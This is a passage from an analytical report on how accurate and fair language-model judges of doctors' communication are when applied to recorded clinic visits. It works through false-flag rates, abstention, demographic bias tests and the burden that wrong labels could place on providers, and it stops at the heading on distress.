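| Plain ensemble | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Agreement-weighted ensemble | – | 0.664 |
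| Trained BERT | 0.753 | 0.581 |

In the preprint, BERT, a small model trained for the task, easily beat the large prompted models, which would suggest that a hospital should train its own judge. In the published version, BERT scores slightly below the best of them. The recordings are the same, so the 0.17 difference between BERT's two scores must come from how the researchers trained or scored it, or from which signals they averaged. That difference is about twice the gap between the best prompted model's score and chance.

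The agreement-weighted ensemble is the published version's main addition. Because performance varied with the patient's race and the part of the visit, the ensemble uses group-level patterns of agreement to weight each answer. It needs only the models' answers, so it works with commercial models whose inner workings users can't see. But the figure of 0.664 uses the best variant of the ensemble for each signal. With several variants and very few examples of some signals, a variant will sometimes score highest by chance, so a hospital that had to choose one in advance should expect a lower score.

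In the abstract of the published version, Bedmutha and colleagues write that the models "reliably detect social signals". The claim is defensible if it means that the models do better than chance overall, since 508 slices and 20 signals give more than 10,000 judgements, enough to reveal even a small advantage. It is much too strong if it means that a provider could rely on a label. Across the models and prompts the researchers compared, an average of 81.39 of the 180 answers about each slice (45%) matched the coders'. Always giving the more common answer for each signal would, by definition, match at least half. The typical answer was therefore far from dependable, although the average includes the weakest models and doesn't show how well the best one can do.

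The following table is this report's own calculation of how many mistakes a model would make at each balanced accuracy. The calculation uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 slices, 100 of which contain some behaviour, and a model that is equally accurate when the behaviour is present and when it is absent.

| Balanced accuracy | True flags | Misses | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.588 | 59 | 41 | 371 | 14% |
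| 0.606 | 61 | 39 | 355 | 15% |
| 0.664 | 66 | 34 | 302 | 18% |
| 0.753 | 75 | 25 | 222 | 25% |

Flagging slices at random would give a precision of 10%. Even the best figure in the table, which the published version no longer supports, would mean three wrong flags for every right one. Real models may not divide their mistakes so evenly. One that rarely flags anything would produce fewer false flags, but its weak discrimination would then lead to more misses.

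All three prompted models are old. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and FLAN-T5 in 2022. Models have improved a great deal since then, so 0.588 is a poor guide to what a model from late 2026 could do. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published results from newer models on these slices.

The closest substitute is the Rochester training study, where GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at 0.759 with the average human rating. The correlation with the outside observers alone was 0.719. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse when it reasoned for longer (0.746). These results are much better than anything in the primary care benchmark, so a current model would probably do better there too. But they are correlations on a graded scale for three skills that the participants were supposed to show. Hasan and colleagues do not report how often the model wrongly found fault with a participant, and that can't be worked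 out from a correlation.

### Fifty-four false flags for two true ones

On the primary care benchmark, Bedmutha and colleagues report a high balanced accuracy of 0.947 for irritation in providers, yet they also list irritation among the signals that were hardest for the models. The base rate explains this discrepancy, since the rates they report imply that the coders saw an irritated provider in only 2 of the 508 slices.

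With two present cases, a model's sensitivity can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the model had missed either slice, its balanced accuracy could not have exceeded 0.75, even with no false flags at all. To reach 0.947, it must have found both. Specificity then follows:

specificity = 2 × 0.947 − 1 = 0.894

The model therefore wrongly flagged 10.6% of the 506 slices without irritation, or 54. By this report's calculation, 2 of its 56 flags were right, a precision of 3.6%.

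A model that always answered no would be right about 506 of the 508 slices, an accuracy of 99.6%, but it would be useless because it would miss both slices where the right answer is yes. The model with the score of 0.947 has a lower accuracy, 89.4%, and a kappa of 0.06, which is barely above chance agreement. All three figures are calculated from the same few counts, but a buyer who saw only one of them could conclude that the tool was nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

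The score also depends heavily on each of the two irritated slices. If the model had missed one of them and made the same false flags, its balanced accuracy on this signal would have been 0.25 lower, at 0.697. If the overall average weights the 20 signals equally, that one slice, about three minutes of talk, moves the average by 0.0125, which is most of the gap between the best single combination (0.588) and the plain ensemble (0.606).

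Finding two out of two is weak evidence that a model would find the next one. A standard 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 16% to 100%. Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty, would hide this. It repeatedly draws new samples from the existing slices and scores each one, but every irritated slice it draws is a copy of one of the two that the model found, so the sensitivity never falls below 100%. The two slices also come from at most two of the 22 providers, which is too few to learn how a model handles the many ways people show irritation.

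Prompts with rated examples carry a further risk. Any real example of an irritated provider from this collection must be one of those two slices. If a prompt included one and the researchers then scored the model on the same slice, the prompt had already given the model half of the answers that determine its sensitivity. A benchmark with so few present cases should take its examples from other recordings and publish them so that outsiders can check for overlap.

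Suppose that a provider sees 20 patients in a day, each visit has six slices (the benchmark's average is 5.6), and the provider is never irritated. The model judges 120 slices and wrongly flags 10.6% of them, or about 13. If the mistakes fall at random, about half of the visits contain at least one. A provider who was irritated as often as those in the recordings would have one irritated slice every two days, and would have to find it among about 25 false flags from those two days.

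This calculation assumes that the model makes false flags as often in the new clinic as it did in recordings from the early 2000s. The actual rate may be higher or lower, but the basic problem would remain even at a specificity of 99%, far above anything implied here. The provider would still get about one false flag a day, and if irritation were as rare as in the benchmark, only 28% of flags would be correct.

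### Demanding stronger evidence

One remedy is to flag a slice only when the model is very sure. If the model gives each slice a score, the user can do this by raising the threshold for a flag. Bedmutha and colleagues worked under a restriction that many hospitals would face. They could read a model's answers but not see the probabilities behind them, so they had no threshold to raise.

A user can work around this by asking for a rating from 1 to 6 and acting only on a 5 or 6, or by asking the same question several times and requiring a yes every time. The second method is probably weaker than it sounds, because a model as consistent as the one Stadler and colleagues tested would mostly repeat its mistakes.

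Where scores are available, raising the threshold always reduces false flags at the expense of more misses. The better the model separates present from absent cases, the fewer present cases it misses at a given rate of false flags. Suppose, for example, that the scores for both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and that a user raises the threshold until the model wrongly flags only 1% of absent cases. A model that started with a balanced accuracy of 0.588 would then find only about 3% of the present cases, so it would flag almost nothing. One that started at 0.664 would find about 7%, and one that started at 0.753 would find about 17%.

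Chen and colleagues provide evidence on this point, because they trained a version of BERT that did produce scores. Its average accuracy over 17 signals was 90.6%, largely because it correctly answered no. They also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all possible thresholds. Random guessing gives an area about equal to the base rate, and a perfect model gives 1. BERT's average was 0.543, but its area was below 0.1 for the patient's irritation, the patient's nervousness and both people's respect. Moving the threshold could not improve results much for those signals, because precision was poor over most of the threshold's range.

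Staff appraisal calls for a higher threshold than private feedback does, but a high threshold also has a drawback there. When the model misses most of the visits in which a provider was irritated, luck partly determines which few providers it catches, and a clean record is almost no evidence that a provider wasn't irritated.

### Adding up many visits

Another possible remedy is to report an average over a visit, a month or a year instead of individual slices. Chen and colleagues averaged their model's predictions over each visit before comparing groups of patients. Averaging reduces random error because mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

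Hasan and colleagues' training study shows how useful this can be. GPT-5.4's rating of a conversation differed from the average human rating by 0.106 on average. The 59 participants' mean score rose from 0.403 in their first conversation with a simulated patient to 0.471 in their second, an increase of only 0.068. Assuming that both figures use the same scale, the typical error on one conversation is larger than the improvement, so a single participant's rise might be nothing but noise. The average rise over all 59 was statistically clear. (There was no comparison group, so the cause may have been familiarity with the system, easier cases or real learning.)

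Averaging does not remove systematic error, because the errors all go in the same direction. When a provider is not irritated, the only mistake the irritation judge can make is to flag irritation, so these mistakes never cancel out. Over thousands of slices, the share flagged for a provider who is never irritated settles at 10.6%, and counting more slices will not lower it.

A hospital could try to subtract the expected false flags:

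estimated true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a provider who is irritated in 2% of slices, a model with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.894 would flag about 12.4%, and the formula would correctly return 2%. Distinguishing this provider from a colleague who is never irritated would take about 2,500 slices from each person, or roughly a month of full working days. The formula also requires the true sensitivity, which cannot be estimated from two slices, and it assumes that the model makes false flags at the same rate for every provider.

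That assumption is the weak point. Suppose a calm provider speaks in short instructions, and the model wrongly flags 12.4% of her slices instead of 10.6%. Her average would match that of the colleague who really is irritated in one slice out of fifty. More visits would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong conclusion.

There is good reason to expect such errors. Bedmutha and colleagues found that slices unusually hard or easy for the models differed in how often they contained emotional phrases, and that these slices often involved physical examinations or attempts to reassure the patient. A provider's specialty determines how much of the day they spend on examinations, so the errors will not be spread evenly across the staff.

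Chen and colleagues report an odd result that suggests the same thing. Their version of BERT did about as well on automatic transcripts as on manual ones, despite a word error rate of 43.3% in the automatic transcripts. The average area under the precision-recall curve even rose, from 0.543 to 0.603. They suggest that the model may benefit from the variation in automatic transcripts. The rise is small compared with the spread between signals, so it may be due to chance, and the error rate is probably an overestimate because the researchers had removed identifying details from the manual transcripts. Still, a model that does as well with so many transcription errors may be relying on broad cues, such as the topic or who talks most, instead of on what people say to each other. Those cues recur across visits with the same provider.

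Averaging also hides the events that people most want to know about. If a provider loses patience for three minutes in a visit of six slices, the visit's average is one in six, which looks like a calm visit. A compromise is to flag a visit only if the model flags at least two of its slices. If mistakes are random, this rule would cut the irritation judge's wrongly flagged visits from about ten a day to between two and three. But it would miss 57% of the visits with one truly irritated slice, and it would catch the other 43% only because the model wrongly flagged another slice as well.

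Averaging over models has the same limitation, since it doesn't remove a bias that the models share. The plain ensemble in the primary care benchmark gained only 0.018 over the best single combination. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, searched for the best voting ensemble of newer models and gained less. Their five-model ensemble had a kappa of 0.6947 against physicians' consensus, compared with 0.6936 for the best single model, and they chose the ensemble using the same questions they scored it on.

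### Letting the model decline to answer

A human coder who cannot tell whether a doctor was irritated can leave the slice for a colleague. A judge model could do the same if its prompt offered a third answer, such as "cannot tell". Philipp and colleagues tested whether models use such an option. Their task was to mark exam answers, which involved medical facts and no conversation, but they compared the models with physicians unusually directly.

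Five language models each answered 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians and nine models then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions, and at least two marked the answers to each of the others. Under the guidelines, physicians and models were to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently.

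The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. An average physician reached 0.709 against the consensus of the other nine, so on agreement alone the model was almost as good as a doctor. Their use of the third option was completely different:

| | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 13.74% |
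| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.50% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models that agreed most with the physicians, gave a definite answer to all 19,000 items. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of items. The other two, which were the smallest, abstained often and agreed least with the physicians. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly more on easy questions than on hard ones.

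The study's design may partly explain why the models did not abstain more often. The prompt told each model that it was a medical expert, then tied abstention to a lack of expertise. The researchers also used the lowest available reasoning settings, which may have made the models less able to detect uncertainty in their answers. The physicians barely agreed on which questions were hard (Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was 0.208), so the comparison by difficulty is rough. Models might abstain more often if the prompt asked them to do so whenever the evidence was thin. But a hospital that merely adds a third option to its prompt should not expect a model to use it as a doctor would.

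Abstaining more often helps only if the model abstains where it would have been wrong. If the irritation judge abstained on a random tenth of slices, it would make about 5 fewer false flags out of 54, but it would also lose a tenth of its true flags, and its precision would stay under 4%. To reach a precision of 50%, it would have to abstain on 52 of the 54 false flags and on neither of the true ones. Philipp and colleagues recommend checking this with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the cases a model answers against the share of cases it answers. If the error rate falls steeply as the model answers fewer cases, the model is abstaining mostly where it would have been wrong.

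The scoring also has to count abstentions. Philipp and colleagues left them out when calculating agreement, which is reasonable for comparing judgements but means that a model could raise its kappa by skipping difficult items. In a clinic, a skipped slice that contains real irritation is a miss unless somebody reads it, so a benchmark should report how many of the skipped slices contain irritation.

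Reading those slices takes time, and so does checking the flags. At an average of 338 words per slice, a person who checked all 56 of the irritation judge's flags would read nearly 19,000 words to confirm two of them. They would still not find the model's misses, because they would read only the slices it flagged.

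## When errors fall unevenly on patients and providers

Most of the calculations so far assumed that a model's mistakes were equally likely to affect anyone. A model is biased if it makes false judgements systematically more often about one group of people than about another. If a model wrongly labels doctors as cold in one slice out of ten, whoever they are, the error is random. If it does so in one slice out of twenty for doctors who grew up speaking English and one out of five for doctors who learned it later, the model is biased. When a third of the doctors learned English later, the overall rate is still one in ten, so the average would not reveal the bias.

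A model can label two groups differently without being biased. If doctors are colder towards some patients, an accurate model will label their communication with those patients as cold more often, which reflects the doctors' bias rather than the model's. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which labels are wrong in each group. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* similarly distinguishes error disparities, where a model is less accurate for a particular group, from outcome disparities, which it links to models picking up too much demographic information.

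### Warmth towards White and non-White patients

The primary care benchmark contains visits by 74 White and 17 non-White patients, and the human coders rated the providers differently in the two groups. Based on the percentages that Bedmutha and colleagues report, 416 slices come from visits with White patients and 92 from visits with non-White patients.

| Coders' label | White patients | Non-White patients | Ratio |
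|---|---|---|---|
| Provider warm | 52.6% | 33.7% | 0.64 |
| Provider engaged | 80.8% | 63.0% | 0.78 |

No language model helped produce these labels, so the gap must come from the doctors, the coders or some other difference between the visits. Because there were only 22 providers, a few reserved doctors who happened to see several of the non-White patients could account for much of the gap.

Chance could also explain the 19-point gap in warmth. If every slice were an independent observation, the gap's 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 to 30 points. But slices from one visit share a doctor, a patient and a mood. In the extreme case, where all the slices in a visit get the same label, the comparison is effectively between 17 observations and 74, and the interval runs from −6 to 44. The correct interval is somewhere between these two, so the gap is probably real in these recordings,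 but its size is very uncertain.

"Non-White" is also a broad group. In the full trial, it included 45 patients of mixed ethnicity, 36 Asian, 33 African American and 23 Hispanic patients, and a few others. If the coded visits had the same mix, about four of the 17 patients were African American. Four patients are too few to show how doctors treat African American patients, let alone how a judge model errs when assessing those doctors.

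### Why equal flag rates are the wrong test

Bedmutha and colleagues checked Llama's labels with the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment guidelines of 1978. If an employer hires 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, and any ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination that calls for a closer look. For a judge model, the share of slices labelled "yes" replaces the share of applicants hired. Llama's labels failed the rule on six signals.

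The four-fifths rule is a tolerant version of demographic parity, which requires the model to give each label equally often in every group. This makes some sense in hiring, where a job is a benefit and the employer decides who gets it. A judge model, however, is supposed to report what happened. As the table shows, the coders' labels fail the rule on both warmth and engagement, so a model that copied the coders perfectly would fail too. To pass on warmth, a model would have to report warmth that the coders did not find or miss warmth that they did. The six failures are therefore a reason to look further, but they do not show that Llama was biased.

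The result also depends on whether one counts the slices a model flags or the slices it clears. If a model flags irritation in 2% of slices in one group and 1% in the other, the ratio is 0.5 and the model fails. The same model clears 98% and 99% of slices, a ratio of about 0.99, and passes easily on that count.

A better test is to compare the model's sensitivity and specificity across the two groups, which shows whether it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. In the following invented example, each group has 100 slices, and the provider is warm in 50 slices in group A and 30 in group B.

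| | True flags | Misses | False flags | Flagged as warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Even-handed model, group B | 24 | 6 | 14 | 38 |
| Equal-rate model, group B | 24 | 6 | 26 | 50 |

The even-handed model misses 20% of warm slices and wrongly labels 20% of cold slices as warm, in both groups. It fails the four-fifths rule because it labels 38% of group B's slices as warm and 50% of group A's, a ratio of 0.76. The equal-rate model achieves perfect demographic parity by wrongly labeling 37% of group B's cold slices as warm. A hospital that chose the equal-rate model for its fairness would wrongly conclude that group B's patients were treated as warmly as group A's.

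Labels can be more trustworthy in one group than in another even when error rates are equal. In the example, 80% of the even-handed model's flags are right in group A but only 63% in group B, because warmth is rarer there. No model that makes false flags can equalise both its error rates and its precision when the base rates differ, so whoever designs the test has to decide which matters more. Equal error rates seem the better choice for a model that measures how doctors treat different patients, because unequal error rates create or hide differences.

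Bedmutha and colleagues also compared balanced accuracy by race, which is closer to the right test but can still miss a bias. A model with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6 in one group, and the reverse in the other, has a balanced accuracy of 0.7 in both, but it wrongly flags cold slices twice as often in the first group. Overall scores are even less informative. Hasan and colleagues chose their judge by its combined agreement and prediction error across all conversations, and a model can come first on both while doing badly on a small group.

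The 17 non-White patients are far too few for a comparison of error rates. They supply 31 warm slices, so a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of about 17 points either way, even if the slices were independent. The coders found patient empathy in only one slice with a non-White patient, so the model's sensitivity there can only be 0 or 1. A benchmark needs about 385 warm slices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 60% to 50%. At the rates in these recordings, that would require about 210 non-White patients, and more after accounting for the similarity of slices within a visit.

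Even with enough patients, comparing error rates cannot reveal a racial bias that the model shares with the coders.

### The finding from 782 visits

Chen and colleagues used an earlier system to draw conclusions about the doctors. They trained it on the 91 coded visits, then ran it on the other 691, which involved 556 White and 135 non-White patients. They compared the two groups on 17 signals.

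Seven signals showed statistically significant differences (p < 0.05). Providers appeared warmer, more engaged and more attentive with White patients, and the paper concludes that they were more patient-centred with these patients. Providers also appeared more dominant and less interactive with White patients, who seemed more nervous and more engaged.

The abstract reports an average accuracy of 90.1% on automatic transcripts. That figure is weak evidence that the comparison is sound, because it comes largely from correct "low" answers. On seven of the 17 signals, fewer than 10% of slices were rated high. The paper also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is more informative. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen high slice above a randomly chosen low one, and guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.763, which is respectable but leaves many mistakes.

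Equal error rates across groups shrink a true difference but don't create a false one. In the invented example, the model with equal error rates reported a gap of 12 points where the real one was 20. A false gap can appear when the error rates differ between groups. Suppose that providers are warm in 40% of slices with each group, and that the model wrongly flags as warm 20% of the remaining slices in one group and 30% in the other. It will then report a gap of 6 points when there is none.

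The finding therefore depends on the fairness check, which was weak. Chen and colleagues tested for demographic parity on a held-out part of the coded visits. For all 17 signals, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups included zero, and they took this to mean that the predictions were fair. But the intervals were very wide. For provider warmth, the model's rate was 9.5 points higher with White patients, with an interval from −11.2 to 28.5, which is compatible with either no gap or a large one.

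The reasoning is also circular. Similar rates for both groups in the coded visits count as evidence that the model is fair, but different rates in the uncoded visits count as evidence that the doctors are not. If doctors treated the groups differently throughout the trial, a good model should have produced different rates in the coded visits too, and so failed the parity test.

Provider engagement is a worrying example. In the coded visits, human coders found more engagement with White patients, at least by the cut-off used in the later study. On the held-out slices, the model predicted engagement less often for White patients, by 10.9 points. This may be noise, since the cut-offs differ and the interval includes zero, but it is a reason for caution because the model then predicted more engagement with White patients in the uncoded visits.

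Chen and colleagues checked the transcription for bias. The word error rate was 51.1% for White patients' visits and 44.3% for non-White patients' visits, and the difference was not significant. (The paper gives 16 non-White patients for this analysis and 17 elsewhere.) But the rates cover everything said in the visit, including the doctor's words, so the software could still have transcribed one group of patients' speech less accurately than the other's.

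Seventeen tests at a threshold of 0.05 will produce about one false alarm on average when no differences exist, and the paper mentions no correction for this. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 17, giving about 0.003. Only provider dominance (p = 0.001) passes at that level, so the difference in warmth (p = 0.009) is no longer significant.

Doctors' dominance, one of the differences that remained, is awkward to interpret because it was higher with White patients. The paper cites earlier work by Cooper and colleagues that found the opposite tendency, with more biased clinicians dominating their conversations with Black patients. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors took control because the White patients were nervous, and that they interacted less with White patients because they were listening attentively. Either explanation could be right, but if more dominance and less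 interaction can both count as better treatment, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the conclusion.

Doctors may well have been colder to non-White patients in this trial. Other research makes that plausible, and the coders' labels also suggest it. The system's predictions add little evidence beyond those labels, because it was trained on them. Having human coders rate a random sample of the 691 visits, without seeing the model's predictions, would be a much better test than further analysis of the model's output.

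### Providers with an accent

All these comparisons group visits by the patient's characteristics, although the models are judging the provider. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of whether judge models make more false judgements about providers with a particular accent, dialect, first language or gender. Chen and colleagues left the providers' demographic data out of their analysis, and 22 providers would have been too few to answer the question anyway. The available evidence comes from other tasks.

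Transcription is the most likely source of trouble. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested speech recognition on home visits by nurses in New York. Amazon's general system had a median word error rate of 33% for White patients and 50% for Black patients, and its medical system had rates of 37% and 54%. Whisper, which Chen and colleagues used, did badly with both groups (72% and 75%), and the difference was not significant.

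*Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a scoping review, reports the 17-point gap, but the figure comes from only ten patients, five in each group. Zolnoori and colleagues also excluded everything the nurses said, so the study can't show whether Black nurses face a similar gap. They may, though nurses may speak more formally at work than patients do at home. The paper cites research by Graham and Roll that found more errors in Whisper's transcripts of some non-native accents, including Vietnamese ones.

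The kinds of error matter as much as their number. Both Amazon systems distorted emotional language most for Black patients, and the general system tended to add emotional words they had not said and also dropped some of their negations. Utterances under five words had an average error rate of 86%, compared with 37% for those of more than 11 words, mainly because the software attributed the short ones to the wrong speaker. Providers express much of their warmth in short remarks such as "I see" or "take your time". If software loses more of these remarks from a provider with a strong accent, the transcript will make that provider seem colder.

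A perfect transcript would not remove the problem, because doctors also word things differently. A doctor working in a second language may say "You take this twice a day" where a colleague would say "I'd like you to try taking this twice a day, if that's all right". The patient may find both doctors equally kind. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges, reports that they often confuse surface features with substance and that their reliability depends on the language they work in. Most of that evidence concerns models that grade other models' text. Still, a judge that mistakes polished phrasing for warmth would mark down the first doctor in every visit, and averaging the scores would not remove the error.

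Gender bias could enter through the reference labels. If coders expect women to be warmer than men, they may give a woman a lower rating than a man for the same words. A model can reproduce this bias from rated examples in its prompt. It can also apply gender stereotypes learned in its original training, since a first name or a patient's "she told me" is enough to reveal a provider's gender in a transcript.

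Some newer models process the audio directly. This avoids transcription errors and keeps the tone of voice, but it also lets the model respond to the accent itself. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested how well such models answered speakers with six accents. A language model grader picked the best and worst answer in each of 238 sets. It most often picked answers to speakers with Eastern European and Chinese accents as the worst (52 and 45 times, where an even split would be about 40), but no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. Direct comparisons between pairs of accents showed a clearer pattern. These effects are small, and the models were helping the speakers, not rating their manner.

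### Changing one detail at a time

Comparing groups of real visits is difficult because the visits differ in many ways. A perturbation test avoids this problem by changing only a detail that should not matter, such as a name or a pronoun, and running the model on both versions of the text. If the answer changes, something other than the relevant facts influenced it. Each case serves as its own comparison, so all 508 slices in the primary care benchmark could help test for bias by race, instead of only the 92 with non-White patients.

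In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to medical decisions. They had a small language model rewrite 100 patient cases so that the patient's gender was swapped or removed, or so that the patient sounded uncertain ("kind of", "maybe") or colourful ("wow", "really"). They turned another 100 cases into conversations and summaries. Four models and 36 medical students then judged, for each version, whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test or referral. The paper reports that changes to gender and style affected the models more than the students, while turning cases into conversations or summaries affected the students more.

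The result on gender and style is weaker than it looks. Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability with mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer to one version reduces uncertainty about the answer to the other. When a model almost always gives the same answer, there is little uncertainty to reduce. A model that recommends home care in 2% of cases can reach at most 0.14 bits, even if it always answers both versions the same way, while a student who recommends it in half of the cases can reach 1 bit. The models recommended home care very rarely, so part of their apparent instability may come from the low base rate.

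*Sense and Sensitivity*, the triage benchmark of September 2026 from some of the same researchers, avoids this problem by measuring accuracy against physicians' majority decisions on the original cases. GPT-4o started at 91.7%, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but lost 10.1 points when the patient's language was rewritten to be colourful. Rewriting might accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and MedGemma-27B lost 1.3, while the physicians gained 0.8.

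That comparison favours the physicians, because the researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians' majority had been stable. The models are also old by now. More importantly, a drop in accuracy doesn't show which way the answers changed. A model that recommends fewer tests whenever the patient is a woman is biased, whereas one that changes its answer equally often in either direction is only unstable. An evaluation that swaps men for women and women for men and reports the average loss in accuracy cannot distinguish the two.

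*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no bias when it varied the patient's race and sex in pain cases, either stating them outright or implying them with a name. Across 24 model configurations and 50 cases written by clinicians, no difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the small differences within individual models favoured Black patients. In a smaller experiment, a single name accounted for one apparent pattern, so the paper recommends using several names per group. It also recommends reporting how much the answers vary when the case is unchanged, and the smallest difference the test could have detected.

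All three studies tested clinical decisions, and none asked a model how a provider came across, so good results on pain are no evidence that the same model would rate two doctors' warmth fairly. Their method also only partly suits judgements of communication. A patient's tone has little bearing on whether they need a blood test, so changing it is a fair perturbation when testing that decision. But the provider's tone is much of what a model rates when it judges communication, and a more hesitant doctor may really be less reassuring.

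Names and pronouns are safer to change. Researchers could give the provider in a transcript several different names, keep every other word the same, and check whether the warmth label changes. This would reveal bias triggered by the name, but not bias that comes from dialect or transcription, because the rest of the wording stays the same. Testing for those biases would require several speakers with different accents to record the same script, with pacing as similar as possible, and the recordings to go through the whole pipeline. Human raters would also need to hear the recordings, since some speakers may sound warmer than others.

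## How wrong judgements could burden providers

A wrong label from a judge model could upset a provider, cost them time, or lead them to talk differently so as to avoid the next one. Whether judge models would do providers more harm than good depends on five claims:

1. The judgements reach providers or their managers.
2. Enough of the judgements are wrong.
3. Providers cannot easily dismiss the wrong ones.
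4. Being monitored or wrongly criticised causes stress.
5. The benefits of the feedback do not outweigh its costs.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that measured stress in providers who received AI feedback on their communication. Most of the evidence on distress therefore comes from other kinds of monitoring and criticism, and some of it doesn't apply well to AI feedback.

### A plan to analyse the tone of visits

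In February 2025 Press Ganey, the patient survey company, announced that it would work with Microsoft to connect Microsoft's AI scribe, DAX Copilot, to its own software, analyse the "content and tone" of conversations between clinicians and patients, and combine the results with patients' survey answers. Fierce Healthcare's *Press Ganey partners with Microsoft in generative AI expansion* contrasts this with ordinary scribes, which only write notes. Press Ganey promised coaching for providers and tools to help healthcare organisations find what needs improvement. It did not say in the announcement whether a manager would see the results for a named provider.

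As of December 2026, the joint product mentioned earlier still appears to be a plan, with no sign of a public release. The tools Press Ganey has launched since then mostly deal with what patients report afterwards. For example, the company describes Narrative HX as software for analysing unstructured feedback, and its *PX Foundations’ spring 2026 release brings new dashboards* describes better reporting of patient experience data. A competitor, NRC Health, has piloted a tool that listens to conversations, but these are between hospital leaders and the people they meet on their rounds.

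The company may still build such a product. The American Hospital Association's *What the Qualtrics Acquisition of Press Ganey Forsta Will Mean* quotes Press Ganey's chief executive, Patrick Ryan, on a plan to build AI agents over 24 months that would supply insights around the clock. A hospital that already has transcripts doesn't need to wait for a product, since a manager can write a prompt asking a language model to judge them. But for now, the claim that judgements will reach providers in ordinary practice is a forecast.

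So far, most people known to have received such feedback are research volunteers. Several studies come from UnBIASED, a project of the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego that aims to make providers aware of bias in how they communicate. Some of its researchers also built the primary care benchmark.

### How accurate the feedback has been

In *Artificial intelligence-generated feedback on social signals in patient-provider communication*, Bedmutha, Bascom and colleagues (2024) from the UnBIASED team recorded 108 visits with 15 clinicians and had human coders rate them. They then used these visits to test models they had trained on much older recordings from the Establishing Focus trial. The models were small statistical ones that used features such as talking time, pauses and interruptions, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

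Balanced accuracy across seven signals ranged from 0.448 for the provider's warmth to 0.577 for the provider's dominance. Reversing every warmth label would have made them slightly more accurate. The warmth model still passed the four-fifths rule, with a near-perfect ratio of 0.994 between White and other patients, because the rule does not measure whether labels are correct.

The results of an earlier test by the same group looked far better. *ConverSense* (Bedmutha, Tsedenbal and colleagues, 2024) describes a web tool that shows providers graphs of four signals. Five clinicians tried it in ten simulated visits, with reported average accuracies between 0.77 and 0.95. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one label is very common, so these figures don't contradict the poor results from real visits.

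A language model from late 2026 should do better than either system, but the improvement may not be enough for rare, unflattering behaviours. As calculated earlier, even a model with 99% specificity would wrongly flag irritation about once a day in a provider who is never irritated. Providers can therefore expect many false judgements about irritation, but the number about common signals such as engagement is much harder to predict.

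### Arguing with a score for warmth

The ConverSense participants saw scores for their own conversations, so they are a rare source of evidence on how providers react to being scored. One thought a score of 2.8 was too low given the concessions she had made to the patient. Three of the five participants trusted the scores somewhat less because they disagreed with them, and average trust was 5.2 out of 10.

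Providers may find it harder to refute a score than to disagree with it. A doctor who gets a wrong warning about a drug interaction can look up the drugs, but has no reference for how warm a conversation was. The participants weren't sure what the signals meant, and they turned to the page of definitions about once for every view of their results. One asked whether a 2.86 was good or bad, and another could not decide whether he really had been less warm than the patient.

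Some providers may also give a computed score more credit than it deserves. One participant, who assesses trainees himself, thought the computational approach was "independent of overt or underlying bias". The models had learned from human coders' ratings, so they could have learned the coders' biases too. A provider who shares his view would find a wrong score harder to dismiss than a colleague's remark.

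Providers in another UnBIASED study anticipated the problem. In *Designing Communication Feedback Systems To Reduce Healthcare Providers' Implicit Biases*, Bascom, Casanova-Perez and colleagues (2024) showed mock-ups of feedback tools to 24 American primary care providers. Sixteen wanted evidence that the displayed measures, such as talking time and interruptions, were meaningful. One pointed out that "not all interruptions are bad", since a provider with 15 minutes sometimes has to interrupt to get the information.

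The best evidence in a dispute is the recording. Clinicians whom Bedmutha and colleagues interviewed after the 108 visits asked for clips next to the graphs, to remind them what had happened. But privacy rules favour deletion. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, NHS England advises that organisations should typically delete recordings and transcripts once there is a verified summary. If a hospital does this before anyone runs a judge model, the model has no conversation to judge. Providers are worst off if the hospital runs the model first, then keeps the label and deletes the conversation. The BMA, the British doctors' union, wants staff to be able to opt out of AI decisions or dispute them, but they would struggle to dispute a label without the recording.

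### Distress

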